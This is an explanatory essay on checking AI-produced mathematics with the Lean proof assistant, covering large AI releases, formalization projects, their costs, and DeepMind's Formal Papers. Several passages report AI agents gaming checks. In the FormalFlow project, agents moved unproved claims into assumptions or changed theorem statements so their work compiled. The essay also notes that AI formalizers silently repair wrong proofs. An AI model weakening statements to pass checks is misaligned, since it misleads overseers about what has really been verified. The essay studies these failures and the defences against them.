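On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. This is by far the largest set of results that anyone could apply this procedure to. The model worked for about three hours on each result. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's notice that the papers are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

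OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and notes that none of the three had Lean code. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count 14 more that needed repairs within the first few days, which they consider normal for research mathematics.

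The withdrawals are only weak evidence that the papers with Lean code are the sound ones. Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. If OpenAI had withdrawn three papers at random, the chance that none had Lean code would be about 0.55³, or 17%. If the three papers shared a single sign error, they count as one event. The better reason to trust the formalized results is that the kernel has checked them, and this applies only to what the Lean code states.

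Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code. For around 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, in every dimension and without restrictions. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary impressive in its own right. A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) believes that the code accompanying a paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a question in topology, has the same defect.

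As Buzzard points out, OpenAI published these files to go with the papers and never claimed that they always covered the main result, so it did not misrepresent them. He has the impression that some formalizations were incomplete when OpenAI decided to release. Readers make a mistake when they see "Lean" beside a title and take it to mean "verified". Partial formalization also occurs elsewhere. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a theorem in probability for which the Lean code covered only one special case.

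The release therefore falls into three groups:

| Group | Size | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Papers without Lean code | About 55% of papers | No formal check supports them |
| Lean code that omits the main theorem | About 38 of 290 theorems | At most, intermediate results are verified |
| Lean code for the main theorem | At most about 252 of 290 theorems | The main theorem is verified, provided that the statement is faithful and the code passes the other tests |

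Nobody has systematically run the tests on the last group. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard said the questions were still unanswered for many of the papers, but that there was no reason to expect the tests to fail.

The group without Lean code deserves more suspicion than its three withdrawals suggest. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed solutions to 372. If just 1% of the other 3,600 or so attempts had produced a wrong proof that looked publishable, about 36 of the 372 results would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. The true figure may be far lower, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how well it screened the proofs. A kernel removes this worry for formal proofs, because it rejects every invalid proof, however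 many the model submits. The formal statements are still a worry, because across thousands of attempts a model has many chances to succeed on a problem that somebody accidentally made too easy.

### Why a checked proof does not certify the printed one

If the formal statement is right and the code passes every test, the theorem is proved, but the proof in the paper may still be wrong.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that people call autoformalization. In one, somebody has already put the theorem into Lean correctly, and the AI has to find a formal proof, with the written proof as a guide. In the other, the AI has to translate a whole text into Lean, including every definition, lemma and argument, without changing its meaning. Success at the first task is easy to recognise, because Lean accepts the proof. But the AI revises its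 attempt until the code compiles, and nothing in this process rewards staying close to the written proof. If the written proof is wrong, the AI has to depart from it.

They demonstrate this with a school-level example. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is nonnegative whenever *x* ≥ −1. Their deliberately wrong proof factorizes *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. This factorization gives −1 at *x* = 0, but *p*(0) is 1. The correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), makes the theorem obvious. When they asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to write the wrong argument as a Lean proof that compiles, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization. Anyone who saw only that the formalization had succeeded might have concluded that the written proof was correct.

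Their main case is OpenAI's proof, released in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can "blow up". This means that a smooth flow under a smooth external force can develop infinite values in finite time. OpenAI released a 166-page paper and a Lean repository, and *From Solvers to Research* reports that the formalization took 17 hours after 88 hours of work on the proof. Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that they diverge.

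One divergence concerns an operator *N*, which differentiates a function along a fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. The proof needs to undo *N* and to control the size of the result. Write ‖*F*‖ with subscript *Cʳ* for the largest value reached by *F* or any of its derivatives up to order *r*. The estimates are

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}, \qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

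The estimate proved in Lean is weaker than the one in the paper because it needs control of one more derivative of *F*. The kernel has therefore not checked the paper's estimate.

In this case the printed estimate is easy to check by hand, given an earlier bound in the paper. Write *F* as a sum of waves with whole-number frequencies *k*. Because *m* + 4 derivatives of *F* are controlled, the wave at frequency *k* has size at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−(*m*+4). By the earlier bound, undoing *N* multiplies this by at most a constant times 1 + |*k*|, and differentiating *m* times multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^*m*. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |*k*|)^−3, and in two dimensions the sum of these terms is finite. The Lean proof needs the additional derivative because it uses an auxiliary result that requires an exponent of −4. This does not affect the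 formal proof, since *F* has derivatives of every order.

The other, deeper divergence is in the proof that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical. Both versions bound an integral involving the difference between the solutions' pressures. The paper's bound depends only on the local size of the difference in velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space. The paper cites a known theorem about certain integral operators, which the Lean proof avoids by working indirectly through derivatives. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds at almost every moment. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare, and neither seems to follow directly from the other.

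They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's printed proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other, which seems right and is more modest than their title. OpenAI has apparently not replied. It could argue that the Lean code is the proof and the paper is an account of it for human readers. This would fit Villatoro (2026), *El problema del milenio de Navier–Stokes y la traducción de Lean*, which describes OpenAI's solution as one written in Lean. But OpenAI described the repository as formalizing "the results presented in" the paper, and many readers will take this to cover more than the final theorem.

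A successful formalization is some evidence that the printed proof is correct, because a correct proof is presumably easier to formalize than a wrong one. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they say that it is no evidence at all. But the evidence may be weak, and it gets weaker as AI systems get better at repairing proofs. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system formalizes 90% of theorems whose written proofs are correct, and 60% of true theorems whose written proofs are wrong, by repairing them along the way. By the rule for updating odds given earlier, a success multiplies the odds that the written proof is wrong by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. If half of the written proofs were wrong to begin with, 40% of those with a successful formalization would be wrong.

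### Checking the intermediate steps

A reader who needs to know whether Lean checked the printed argument has to compare it with the Lean code lemma by lemma. Asher did this for selected parts of Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem. One AI agent compared the statements in a source paper with the Lean code and reported the differences. Another agent checked the report against the paper and the code, challenged apparent mismatches and looked for code the first had overlooked. Asher gives page numbers and links to a fixed revision of the code so others can confirm each comparison.

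The final statement matched, but the intermediate results often differed from the papers they came from. Some covered only Frey curves, the special curves that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce, where the original theorem was more general. Others used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated revealed a mathematical error in the papers or the Lean code. The differences matter a great deal to someone who wants to cite one of the general theorems along the way as verified, but not to someone who only wants to know whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

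Bastounis and colleagues also used AI to look for mismatches. ChatGPT found each of the two Navier–Stokes discrepancies in a little over three minutes, although the researchers had told it which passage concerned them. Confirming the discrepancies by hand was slow and delicate.

An AI's report that there are no mismatches is harder to check than a report of a mismatch, which points to two passages that a person can compare. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checks for faithfulness. Members of the Lean community soon disputed this, as Bastounis and colleagues recount. Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the results proved from an algebraic geometry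 textbook were exactly those that Mathlib already contained.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues go further and argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in general. Their argument starts with a simple-looking text whose author has a computer-generated list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. For one of them, *p*, the author defines *n* as the least natural number for which *p*(*n*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and notes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

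The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if *n* exists. A faithful translator therefore has to know whether there is an *n* for which the equation has no solution, and should refuse to translate the text if there isn't. For a single *n*, deciding whether such an equation has a solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. It is as hard as the halting problem, which is predicting whether a program will ever stop. The translator's problem is harder still, because even with a device that solved the halting problem, it would have to test *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the search would never end if every equation had a solution. Bastounis and colleagues show that no algorithm equipped with such a device can answer the question for every polynomial, and that translating other texts requires answering even harder questions, without limit.

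Lean doesn't catch the problem if the translation uses `sInf`. When *p* is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n*, the equation *p* = 0 always has a solution, with *x*₁ = *n* and *x*₂ = 0, so the author's number does not exist. But the translation sets *n* to 0 and *r* to 1, and Lean accepts the algebra.

The mathematics is sound, but it concerns the worst case. It shows that no translator can handle every possible text, but it doesn't measure how often translators fail on the texts that mathematicians write. The limit also applies to human translators, who can't decide these questions in general either. In the example, the translator can write the missing assumption into the theorem, as in "if such an *n* exists, then…", and leave the reader to decide whether the author was entitled to assume it. It can also decline to translate, which Bastounis and colleagues recommend for ambiguous cases and which is consistent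 with their theorem. Their examples of actual mistranslations are better evidence of a problem than the impossibility result is.

### Is trusting Lean an appeal to authority?

Some mathematicians have a more basic objection. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing claims verified in Lean, as Friedman does, is "basically an appeal to authority". In Friedman's view, mathematicians do not know that OpenAI's results are true unless they have studied the results and been convinced themselves.

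By that standard, mathematicians know rather little, because most of them use theorems whose proofs they have never read, trusting the author and a referee or two. Lean at least replaces much of this trust with a procedure that a doubter can repeat. The doubter can write the challenge file, choose the permitted axioms and run several kernels, all without trusting OpenAI. Few people repeat the procedure for very large proofs, as Buzzard's trouble with memory illustrates, but it is enough that some hostile and competent people can.

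Friedman has a stronger case if knowing a result means understanding why it is true. A kernel's acceptance of a proof does not provide that understanding, and a printed proof that differs from the formal one may give readers a false sense of it. In a September 2026 declaration quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, 25 Fields Medal winners treat understanding as the primary goal of mathematics and solving problems as a proxy for it.

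The objection also has merit when it comes to comparing the formal statement with the intended theorem, the one step that no program can repeat for the reader. Someone who lacks the expertise to make that comparison has to rely on an authority, and it helps to know who the authority is. Friedman points out that OpenAI's papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, which is highly unusual in mathematics. No named mathematician has vouched that the formal statements match the problems they are supposed to solve.

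## How to formalize a published paper

If nobody has formalized a result, a reader who wants it verified has to formalize it or persuade someone else to. A few years ago that took months or years of work by people fluent in both Lean and the paper's subject. AI systems now write most of the code. People still decide what to prove, check what the formal statements mean, and choose what to do when the paper turns out to be wrong.

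### Choosing the claims and fixing the definitions

Formalizing only the main theorem takes the least work, because the formal proof can follow any route. Verifying the printed argument takes much more work, since every lemma has to be formalized as the paper states it. One can also start with the part most likely to be wrong. In December 2020 Peter Scholze of the University of Bonn publicly asked for a check of a proof so complicated that Scholze was unsure of it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, about a dozen mathematicians worked on the Liquid Tensor Experiment, as the project was called. By the end of May 2021 they had formalized the part that Scholze doubted most, and it was correct.

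Next come the definitions. A good example is sphere packing, the problem of how densely equal balls can fill space. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions the best arrangement is a regular one called the E₈ lattice, which fills π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25%. Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8*, describe a project that began in March 2024 to put this proof into Lean. They define a packing as a set of centres together with a positive distance and a proof that any two centres are at least that far apart. Its density is the share of a very large ball that the packing fills, in the limit as the large ball grows. The main theorem is then one line:

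```lean
theorem SpherePacking.MainTheorem :
    SpherePackingConstant 8 = E8Packing.density
```

This says that no packing beats E₈. It does not mention the number π⁴/384, which needs a theorem of its own.

A formal definition often has to specify something that the paper leaves open. Viazovska defines two functions by integrals along paths in the complex plane and does not specify the paths, because every reasonable path gives the same answer. In Lean, the team had to specify them, and chose paths made of horizontal and vertical segments because the proof later has to move the paths and Mathlib's theorems justified this only for rectangles. It helps to check which results the library contains before fixing a definition, since changing the definition later means redoing everything built on it.

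### Writing the blueprint

A *blueprint* is a version of the proof written for whoever will formalize it. It breaks the argument into small definitions and lemmas in ordinary mathematical language, fills in steps that the paper skips, and links each item to its Lean counterpart. It also records which items each one uses. These links form a dependency graph, which for sphere packing looks roughly like this:

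| | Result | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Definitions of packing and density | |
| B | Any function that meets certain conditions gives an upper limit on density (Cohn and Elkies, 2003) | A |
| C | Viazovska's two functions are unchanged by the Fourier transform, one of them up to a minus sign | Theory of modular forms, moving of paths |
| D | Two inequalities between modular forms | Theory of modular forms |
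| E | A combination of the two functions meets the conditions in B and gives the limit π⁴/384 | C, D |
| F | The E₈ packing has density π⁴/384 | A |
| G | Main theorem | B, E, F |

C and D do not depend on each other, so different people can work on them at the same time. The graph also shows which unproved results are blocking others. By early 2026 the team still had no formal proof of C, so it could not complete the proofs of E or the main theorem.

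Writing a blueprint is slow. The one for the initial phase of Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem is 86 pages long, according to Anthropic. But large projects seem to need something like it, even when AI does the work. Anthropic's first attempts to formalize the same theorem failed because the Claude agents quickly lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform built by a group that included researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me maintains a shared graph of theorem statements, which the agents used to choose what to prove next. It also keeps a plain-language description of each statement so that others can find and reuse it.

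By Anthropic's own account, the successful run had a new system for directing the agents as well as a different platform. This does not quite support The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, which says only the platform changed between the failed attempts and the successful one. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

A graph like this needs a final check as a whole. Prove2Me tests each theorem separately and assumes that the results the theorem uses are true, so if theorem X relied on Y and Y on X, both could pass although neither had been proved. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, describes the agents' plan to recompile everything outside the platform, match every proof to its statement, and confirm that the graph had no loops. One agent told the team that until then,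 "Proved" meant only that each piece had passed by itself.

### Proving cited results or assuming them

Most papers rely on theorems that they cite without proof. If Mathlib has the theorem, the formalizer can use it. If not, this is usually the most expensive decision in the project:

| Choice | Cost | What the main theorem then certifies |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the cited theorem in full | Highest, but others can reuse the work | The result itself |
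| Prove only the case that the paper needs | Lower, with less to reuse | The result itself |
| Put the cited theorem into the statement as a hypothesis | Low | The result, if the cited theorem holds |
| Declare the cited theorem an axiom | Low | The result, if the cited theorem holds |

The last two differ mainly in where a reader will find the assumption. Schematically, with `derive` standing for the part of the argument that the formalizer has proved:

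```lean
axiom cited : CitedTheorem
theorem main₁ : MainResult := derive cited

theorem main₂ (h : CitedTheorem) : MainResult := derive h
```

`#print axioms` lists `cited` for `main₁` but nothing unusual for `main₂`, because there the assumption is part of the statement. So a theorem can have a clean axiom list and still depend on a result that nobody has formalized.

That happened in a case reported in *PaperFormalizer* (2026), which presents a system for authors who want to formalize their own papers. The system proved all seven results of a statistics paper with only Lean's standard axioms, but took one rate of convergence from another paper as an explicit assumption. This is a sensible choice, and the system lists such assumptions in its report. It also compares each citation with its source and reports any place where the paper relies on more than the cited theorem states. This check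 is important because if the formalizer misstates a cited theorem and the misstated version is false, Lean may accept a false main result.

It is usually better to assume a cited result as a hypothesis than as an axiom, because readers will see a hypothesis in the theorem's statement and it affects only the theorems that mention it. It is reasonable to assume the cited results first, finish the paper's own argument, and then prove the cited results that are recent or in doubt.

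Anthropic assumed nothing without proof, which explains much of the size of its proof. Wiles's argument uses deep theorems by Mazur, by Ribet, and by Langlands and Tunnell, and Claude proved each of them in the special cases that Fermat's Last Theorem needs. The choice of proof also determines which theorems are needed. Xena's *FLT* (2026) explains that Claude followed a 1995 exposition, while Buzzard's project follows a more modern proof.

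### Proving the lemmas

It is common to write all the statements first, with `sorry` in place of each proof, and start proving once the whole project compiles. This shows early on whether the pieces fit together. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *M2F*, automated this approach. Their system works in two stages:

1. It splits a document into definitions and theorems, orders them by dependency, writes a Lean skeleton for each and repairs the skeletons until everything compiles.
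2. It freezes the statements and replaces each `sorry` with a proof.

A language model proposes small edits throughout, and the system keeps an edit only if Lean confirms progress. In the second stage, an edit has to reduce the number of errors, or reduce the number of `sorry`s without adding errors. In about three weeks, M2F turned 312 pages of real analysis, 140 pages of convex analysis and 27 pages from research papers into 153,853 lines of Lean with no `sorry` left. Wang and colleagues estimate that experts would typically have needed months or years.

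Freezing the statements stops an agent from weakening a theorem it can't prove. But the acceptance rule uses only Lean's output, so if the first stage produces a statement that is too weak, the second stage will still prove it. M2F links each declaration to the passage it came from, so a person can compare the two.

In the Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones early. On the last day, one reviewer approved a false lemma after arguing that a certain case was fine. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The agents estimated difficulty poorly. They expected one step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part.

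### Reviewing the statements

*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what goes wrong. It describes how a logic textbook was turned into about 85,000 lines of Lean. AI agents wrote most of the code, using models that are now several generations old. The researchers still spent about six person-months on the project, tracked more than 600 issues, and rewrote roughly 30% of the major definitions, implicit assumptions and core theorems.

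Agents often missed standing assumptions. In a textbook, all formulas "in the rest of this section" may be assumed to have a certain form. An agent that reads only the passage around a later theorem misses this and writes a theorem that nobody can prove. Agents also wrote vacuous statements, which looked right but were so loose that unintended objects satisfied them. The lemmas that followed were easy to prove but no longer had the same meaning as in the book.

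The third problem was workarounds built on a false definition. The book has a rule for proving that something holds for all *x*: prove it for an arbitrary *y*. The rule is valid only if *y* appears nowhere else in the conclusion or its assumptions. Without that condition, one could assume that *y* is even and conclude that every number is even. The book states the condition at the end of a long definition, and the agent left it out. Lean and the earlier checks accepted the definition. Much later, an agent repeatedly failed to prove a theorem about the rules and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. Agents tend to work around such a problem, and each workaround adds code that somebody has to throw away. A person eventually traced the failure back through the dependency graph to the definition. When several proofs that use the same definition get stuck, the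 definition is the first thing to check.

Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, met similar problems when formalizing a result from a research paper. MIP\* = RE is a theorem about how much a referee can learn by questioning two powerful provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate. Its proof relies on a test of whether the provers answer as if they were evaluating a polynomial of low degree. The formalized theorem says that provers who usually pass the test must be answering in nearly that way. It was a good target because an error in the analysis of an earlier version of the test had undermined the original proof of MIP\* = RE.

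Their system, FormalFlow, runs the project much as a software company would. The paper, blueprint, code and list of open tasks are in one shared repository. An agent takes a task whose prerequisites are ready and submits its work, which other agents compare with the paper before it is added to the repository. The reviewing agents load their instructions from a protected copy, so no agent can relax the rules for its own submission. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines over 63 days. The human supervisors organized the blueprint with the agents, set goals, ruled on disagreements with the paper, and audited the final theorem and its definitions. One of the auditors was an author of the original paper.

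By April 29 only one explicit `sorry` remained, in the main theorem, but 114 of the 283 results and definitions that the blueprint tracked were not fully formalized. Agents that could not prove something had often moved it into the assumptions of a lemma, or changed the statement. One lemma was supposed to construct an object, but its Lean version assumed that the object existed. Another was supposed to show that two formulas for the same operator agree, but an agent had defined the operator by the second formula, so there was nothing left to prove. Restoring the intended statements raised the number of `sorry`s from one to ten before it fell to zero on May 23.

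Counting `sorry`s is therefore a bad measure of progress when agents can edit statements. M2F's rule shares this weakness, since it would have rejected those repairs for increasing the count. FormalFlow's developers added scanners for suspicious patterns, such as a hypothesis that repeats the theorem's conclusion. But 55% of the 21,651 review comments and reports on the project concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper, which are hard to check by matching patterns.

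### Repairing gaps

Sometimes a proof fails because the paper is wrong. In FormalFlow, an agent that suspects this writes a note with the paper's claim, the obstacle, a proposed correction and its effect on later results. A person then decides whether to correct the paper, repair the Lean code or close the note. Agents wrote 25 such notes. Some led to changes in the published theorem, which needed two tighter conditions. The parameter *k* must be positive, and it must be at least 400*md* rather than the printed *md*, where *m* is the number of variables and *d* the degree. Several intermediate error bounds were also wrong, but the final bound still holds under the corrected conditions. Lu and colleagues later proved a better one, with an error exponent of 1/8192 instead of 1/40000.

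Many errors have more than one possible repair, and the PaperFormalizer system leaves the important choices to the author. It first converts the paper into a dependency graph and reviews every statement in ordinary language. Then it plans what to formalize, writes the Lean statements, proves them, and links each one to the paper. It stops for the author in two main situations:

- A statement has several sensible readings and the context does not settle which one the author meant. Lean would accept a proof of any of them.
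- A repair would substantially change a main result. The logically smallest change may give up the part of the result that the author cares about most.

The system makes smaller repairs itself and marks them in the paper, where the author can object.

The developers tried the system on their own statistics paper about how a treatment affects outcomes in extreme conditions, and five of the paper's seven results did not hold as printed. The central formula estimates the effect from people who received the treatment, assuming that treatment was as good as random given people's recorded characteristics. The system found a counterexample in which a coin flip decides who is treated. For treated people, the outcome under treatment equals the size *W* of an unobserved shock. For untreated people, the outcome they would have had under treatment is a different function of *W*, which has the same overall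 distribution but is small when *W* is large. Treatment then looks random overall, although the two groups differ sharply in extreme conditions. The formula gives 3/2, while the true effect, averaged over both groups, is 3/4.

The repairs the authors accepted include one that keeps the formula and adds the missing assumption. The run also made 94 implicit readings explicit and produced about 26,000 lines of Lean. The system also checked two more of their papers. All twelve results in one held as printed. In the other, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two minor ones that could not be repaired.

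Anyone formalizing someone else's paper lacks the authority to make these decisions. *PaperFormalizer* warns that a repair made without the author is only a best guess. The honest course is to publish the printed claim and the repaired claim side by side and call only the repaired one verified.

### How much the cost has fallen

Before AI, large formalizations took specialist teams years. Lu and colleagues give sizes for the formalizations of the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is about finite groups with an odd number of elements, and the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal balls in three dimensions is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Thomas Hales settled the conjecture in 1998, and a complete formal proof appeared in 2015, according to *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018).

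People had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean for sphere packing in dimension 8 when Gauss, an AI system from the startup Math, Inc., finished the formal proof in five days. Gauss then formalized the proof for dimension 24 in two weeks. Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* quotes a co-founder of the company saying that Gauss received only the paper for this second proof. The article gives the proof's length as about 120,000 lines, while EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* (2026) gives it as more than 200,000.

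| Project | Written by | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feit–Thompson theorem | People | Over 150,000 | Years |
| Kepler conjecture | People | Over 500,000 | Years |
| Liquid Tensor Experiment, most doubtful part | About a dozen people | | About six months |
| Sphere packing, dimension 8 | People, then Gauss | 80,000, later cut to 60,000 | About two years, then five days |
| Sphere packing, dimension 24 | Gauss | 120,000 to over 200,000 | Two weeks |
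| 479 pages of analysis | M2F | 153,853 | Three weeks |
| Polynomial test for MIP\* = RE | FormalFlow's agents | 126,367 | 63 days |
| Second component of MIP\* = RE | FormalFlow's agents, with newer models | 118,732 | 298.5 hours |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | 13 million | 11 days |

Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty, because AI systems write repetitive code and the two oldest projects used other proof assistants. The times are a better guide. FormalFlow's second theorem took about 12 days of working time, a fifth as long as its first, although it could build on the library written for the first.

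The costs are harder to compare. The Fermat run used about six billion output tokens (the units of text that a model writes). The Next Web estimates that these would cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar model, or about $10 for each of the 29,500 intermediate theorems. This estimate excludes the text the agents read and, apparently, the failed attempts. Buzzard's grant for the same theorem is £1 million over five years, but it also pays for adding number theory to Mathlib and for a document that helps people explore the modern proof.

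Checking the result also takes a lot of computing time. On the large machine that Buzzard borrowed, the Fermat proof took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, according to The Next Web. Dvořák (2025), in *Mathlib as a PC benchmark*, compiled Mathlib in 15 minutes on a fast desktop and in 6.5 hours on an older computer. At twenty times that, the Fermat proof would take about five hours on the desktop and more than five days on the older computer. Both have far less memory than the borrowed machine. Buzzard also had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, to look for cheating. It found about 100, which defined a harmless tactic.

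### Do authors of AI-obtained proofs owe readers a formalization?

Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, argues that proofs by language models should be required to come with formalizations. These proofs often contain subtle mistakes, and a formal proof is both more likely to be right and easier to check than a long, unfamiliar informal one. Without this requirement, referees would face a flood of quickly generated papers. The Leiden Declaration of June 2026, a widely endorsed statement on AI in mathematics, calls for formalizations only where they are feasible and appropriate.

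Boldt considers the objection that it is unfair to demand this only of people who use AI, and replies that they do much less work than other mathematicians and should accept a higher burden of proof. The better reply is that readers have less reason to trust people who use AI, because spending a year on a proof is some evidence of care, and that evidence is missing when a model produces the proof in three hours.

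Boldt does not address cost, the more serious objection. That objection is now weak in areas that Mathlib covers well. Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, in three days. In other areas, the formalizer may first have to build a whole theory. Claude did that for Fermat's Last Theorem, at a price few mathematicians could afford. A strict rule would therefore favour AI companies and well-covered fields. Allowing authors to state cited theorems as hypotheses would remove most of the difference in cost, while still checking everything new in the paper.

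Others object that the code is unreadable. Hariharan and colleagues found that Gauss repeated itself, wrote proofs hundreds of lines long, and proved trivialities such as 4 = 2 + 2. Cutting its 80,000 lines to 60,000 was harder than generating them. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem. The team wanted to understand the proof better and build a library for later work, and a correct but messy proof fell well short of those goals. Mathlib would not accept the Fermat code in its current form either, and it already has about 3,000 open submissions.

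Boldt doesn't demand library-quality code, and this is a good reason not to, but it doesn't justify dropping the demand for code altogether, because a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true doesn't have to read the proof. AI-written code can also be good enough to build on. For example, Thomas Vidick has since completed a formal proof of MIP\* = RE on top of the FormalFlow library. That library had more tidying than most, because about a third of its review comments concerned exposition and design.

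## How to tell an error in a paper from an error in its formalization

A formalizer who cannot prove a paper's theorem in Lean has learned little about whether the theorem is true. Even when the paper is correct, the proof may need more time or a theory that Mathlib lacks, or an earlier definition in the formalization may be wrong.

A formal disproof is much stronger evidence of an error than a failed attempt at a proof. In a disproof, somebody has proved the negation of the formal statement, usually by constructing a counterexample, and the kernel has accepted the proof. Lack of time or library material cannot explain that. Unless the kernel has a bug, the theorem in the paper is false, the formal statement differs from the printed one, or the disproof relies on a false axiom.

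### Google DeepMind's Formal Papers

In December 2026, more than a thousand papers acquired a formal disproof of this kind almost overnight. Google DeepMind had released Formal Papers, a collection of research papers in mathematics and computer science that AI, mostly the model Gemini 4, had rewritten in Lean. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) dates the first repositories to December 2 and reports that an outside survey by Vibe Math Lab counted 27,939 papers on December 5. The collection has repositories for every period back to before 1500, but Noles notes in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code* that 19 of the 42 still contain only a README and a licence, and that 94% of the papers date from 2020 or later.

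For each paper, the AI wrote the definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean and submitted them to Lean's kernel. When it could not prove a statement, it sometimes looked for a counterexample. If Lean accepted the counterexample, the paper's record lists the statement under "Refuted Key Results". 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 records have this section.

One of them concerns a paper on Bayesian learning. Some of its derivations take for granted that a loss function, which measures how badly a model fits the data, has a lowest value that it actually reaches. The AI's counterexample is a loss that keeps falling towards 0 and never gets there. The function e^(−*x*) behaves like this, and the Lean proof that it has no minimum is short:

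```lean
import Mathlib

theorem no_min : ¬ ∃ x : ℝ, ∀ y : ℝ, Real.exp (-x) ≤ Real.exp (-y) := by
  rintro ⟨x, hx⟩
  have h := hx (x + 1)
  have h' : Real.exp (-(x + 1)) < Real.exp (-x) :=
    Real.exp_lt_exp.mpr (by linarith)
  linarith
```

The proof assumes that the minimum is at some *x* and then finds a smaller value at *x* + 1. Lean can confirm that no minimum exists, but not that the paper needed one.

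No human expert has systematically checked the records. Their metadata labels them "agent-reviewed" and "not-contacted", meaning that AI agents reviewed them and nobody had yet asked the papers' authors. The project's website, Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, shows the printed and formal statements side by side so that readers can compare them. According to the site, the proofs contain no `sorry`, but the faithfulness of the statements, the wording of cited theorems and the AI's remarks "remain experimental and require human verification." Radar Digital reports that DeepMind also warns against automatically treating a discrepancy as an error in the paper, since it may come from an implicit assumption, a mathematical convention or a mistranslation. For each of the 1,109 papers, an AI wrote down a version of a key result and then disproved that version, which isn't enough to call the paper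 refuted.

### Megatheorems

Many of these papers cite theorems that nobody has formalized. When the library has no proof of a well-known result, Formal Papers adds the result as an axiom, which it calls a *megatheorem*. Proofs that use a megatheorem are conditional on it, so the project records these dependencies in each paper's metadata and keeps a public ledger of megatheorems.

As with any cited result, the AI also has to word the megatheorem correctly. For illustration, take the theorem that a continuous function on a closed and bounded interval has a minimum. (Mathlib contains this one, so nobody would need to assume it.) Suppose that the AI forgot the interval:

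```lean
axiom mega : ∀ f : ℝ → ℝ, Continuous f → ∃ x, ∀ y, f x ≤ f y

theorem anything (P : Prop) : P :=
  absurd (mega (fun x => Real.exp (-x)) (by fun_prop)) no_min
```

The axiom now implies that e^(−*x*) has a minimum, which contradicts `no_min`, so Lean can prove any statement `P` and its negation. A badly worded megatheorem can therefore produce a false disproof as easily as a false proof. Even a minor mistake can make a true result look false, without an agent noticing the mistake or deliberately exploiting it.

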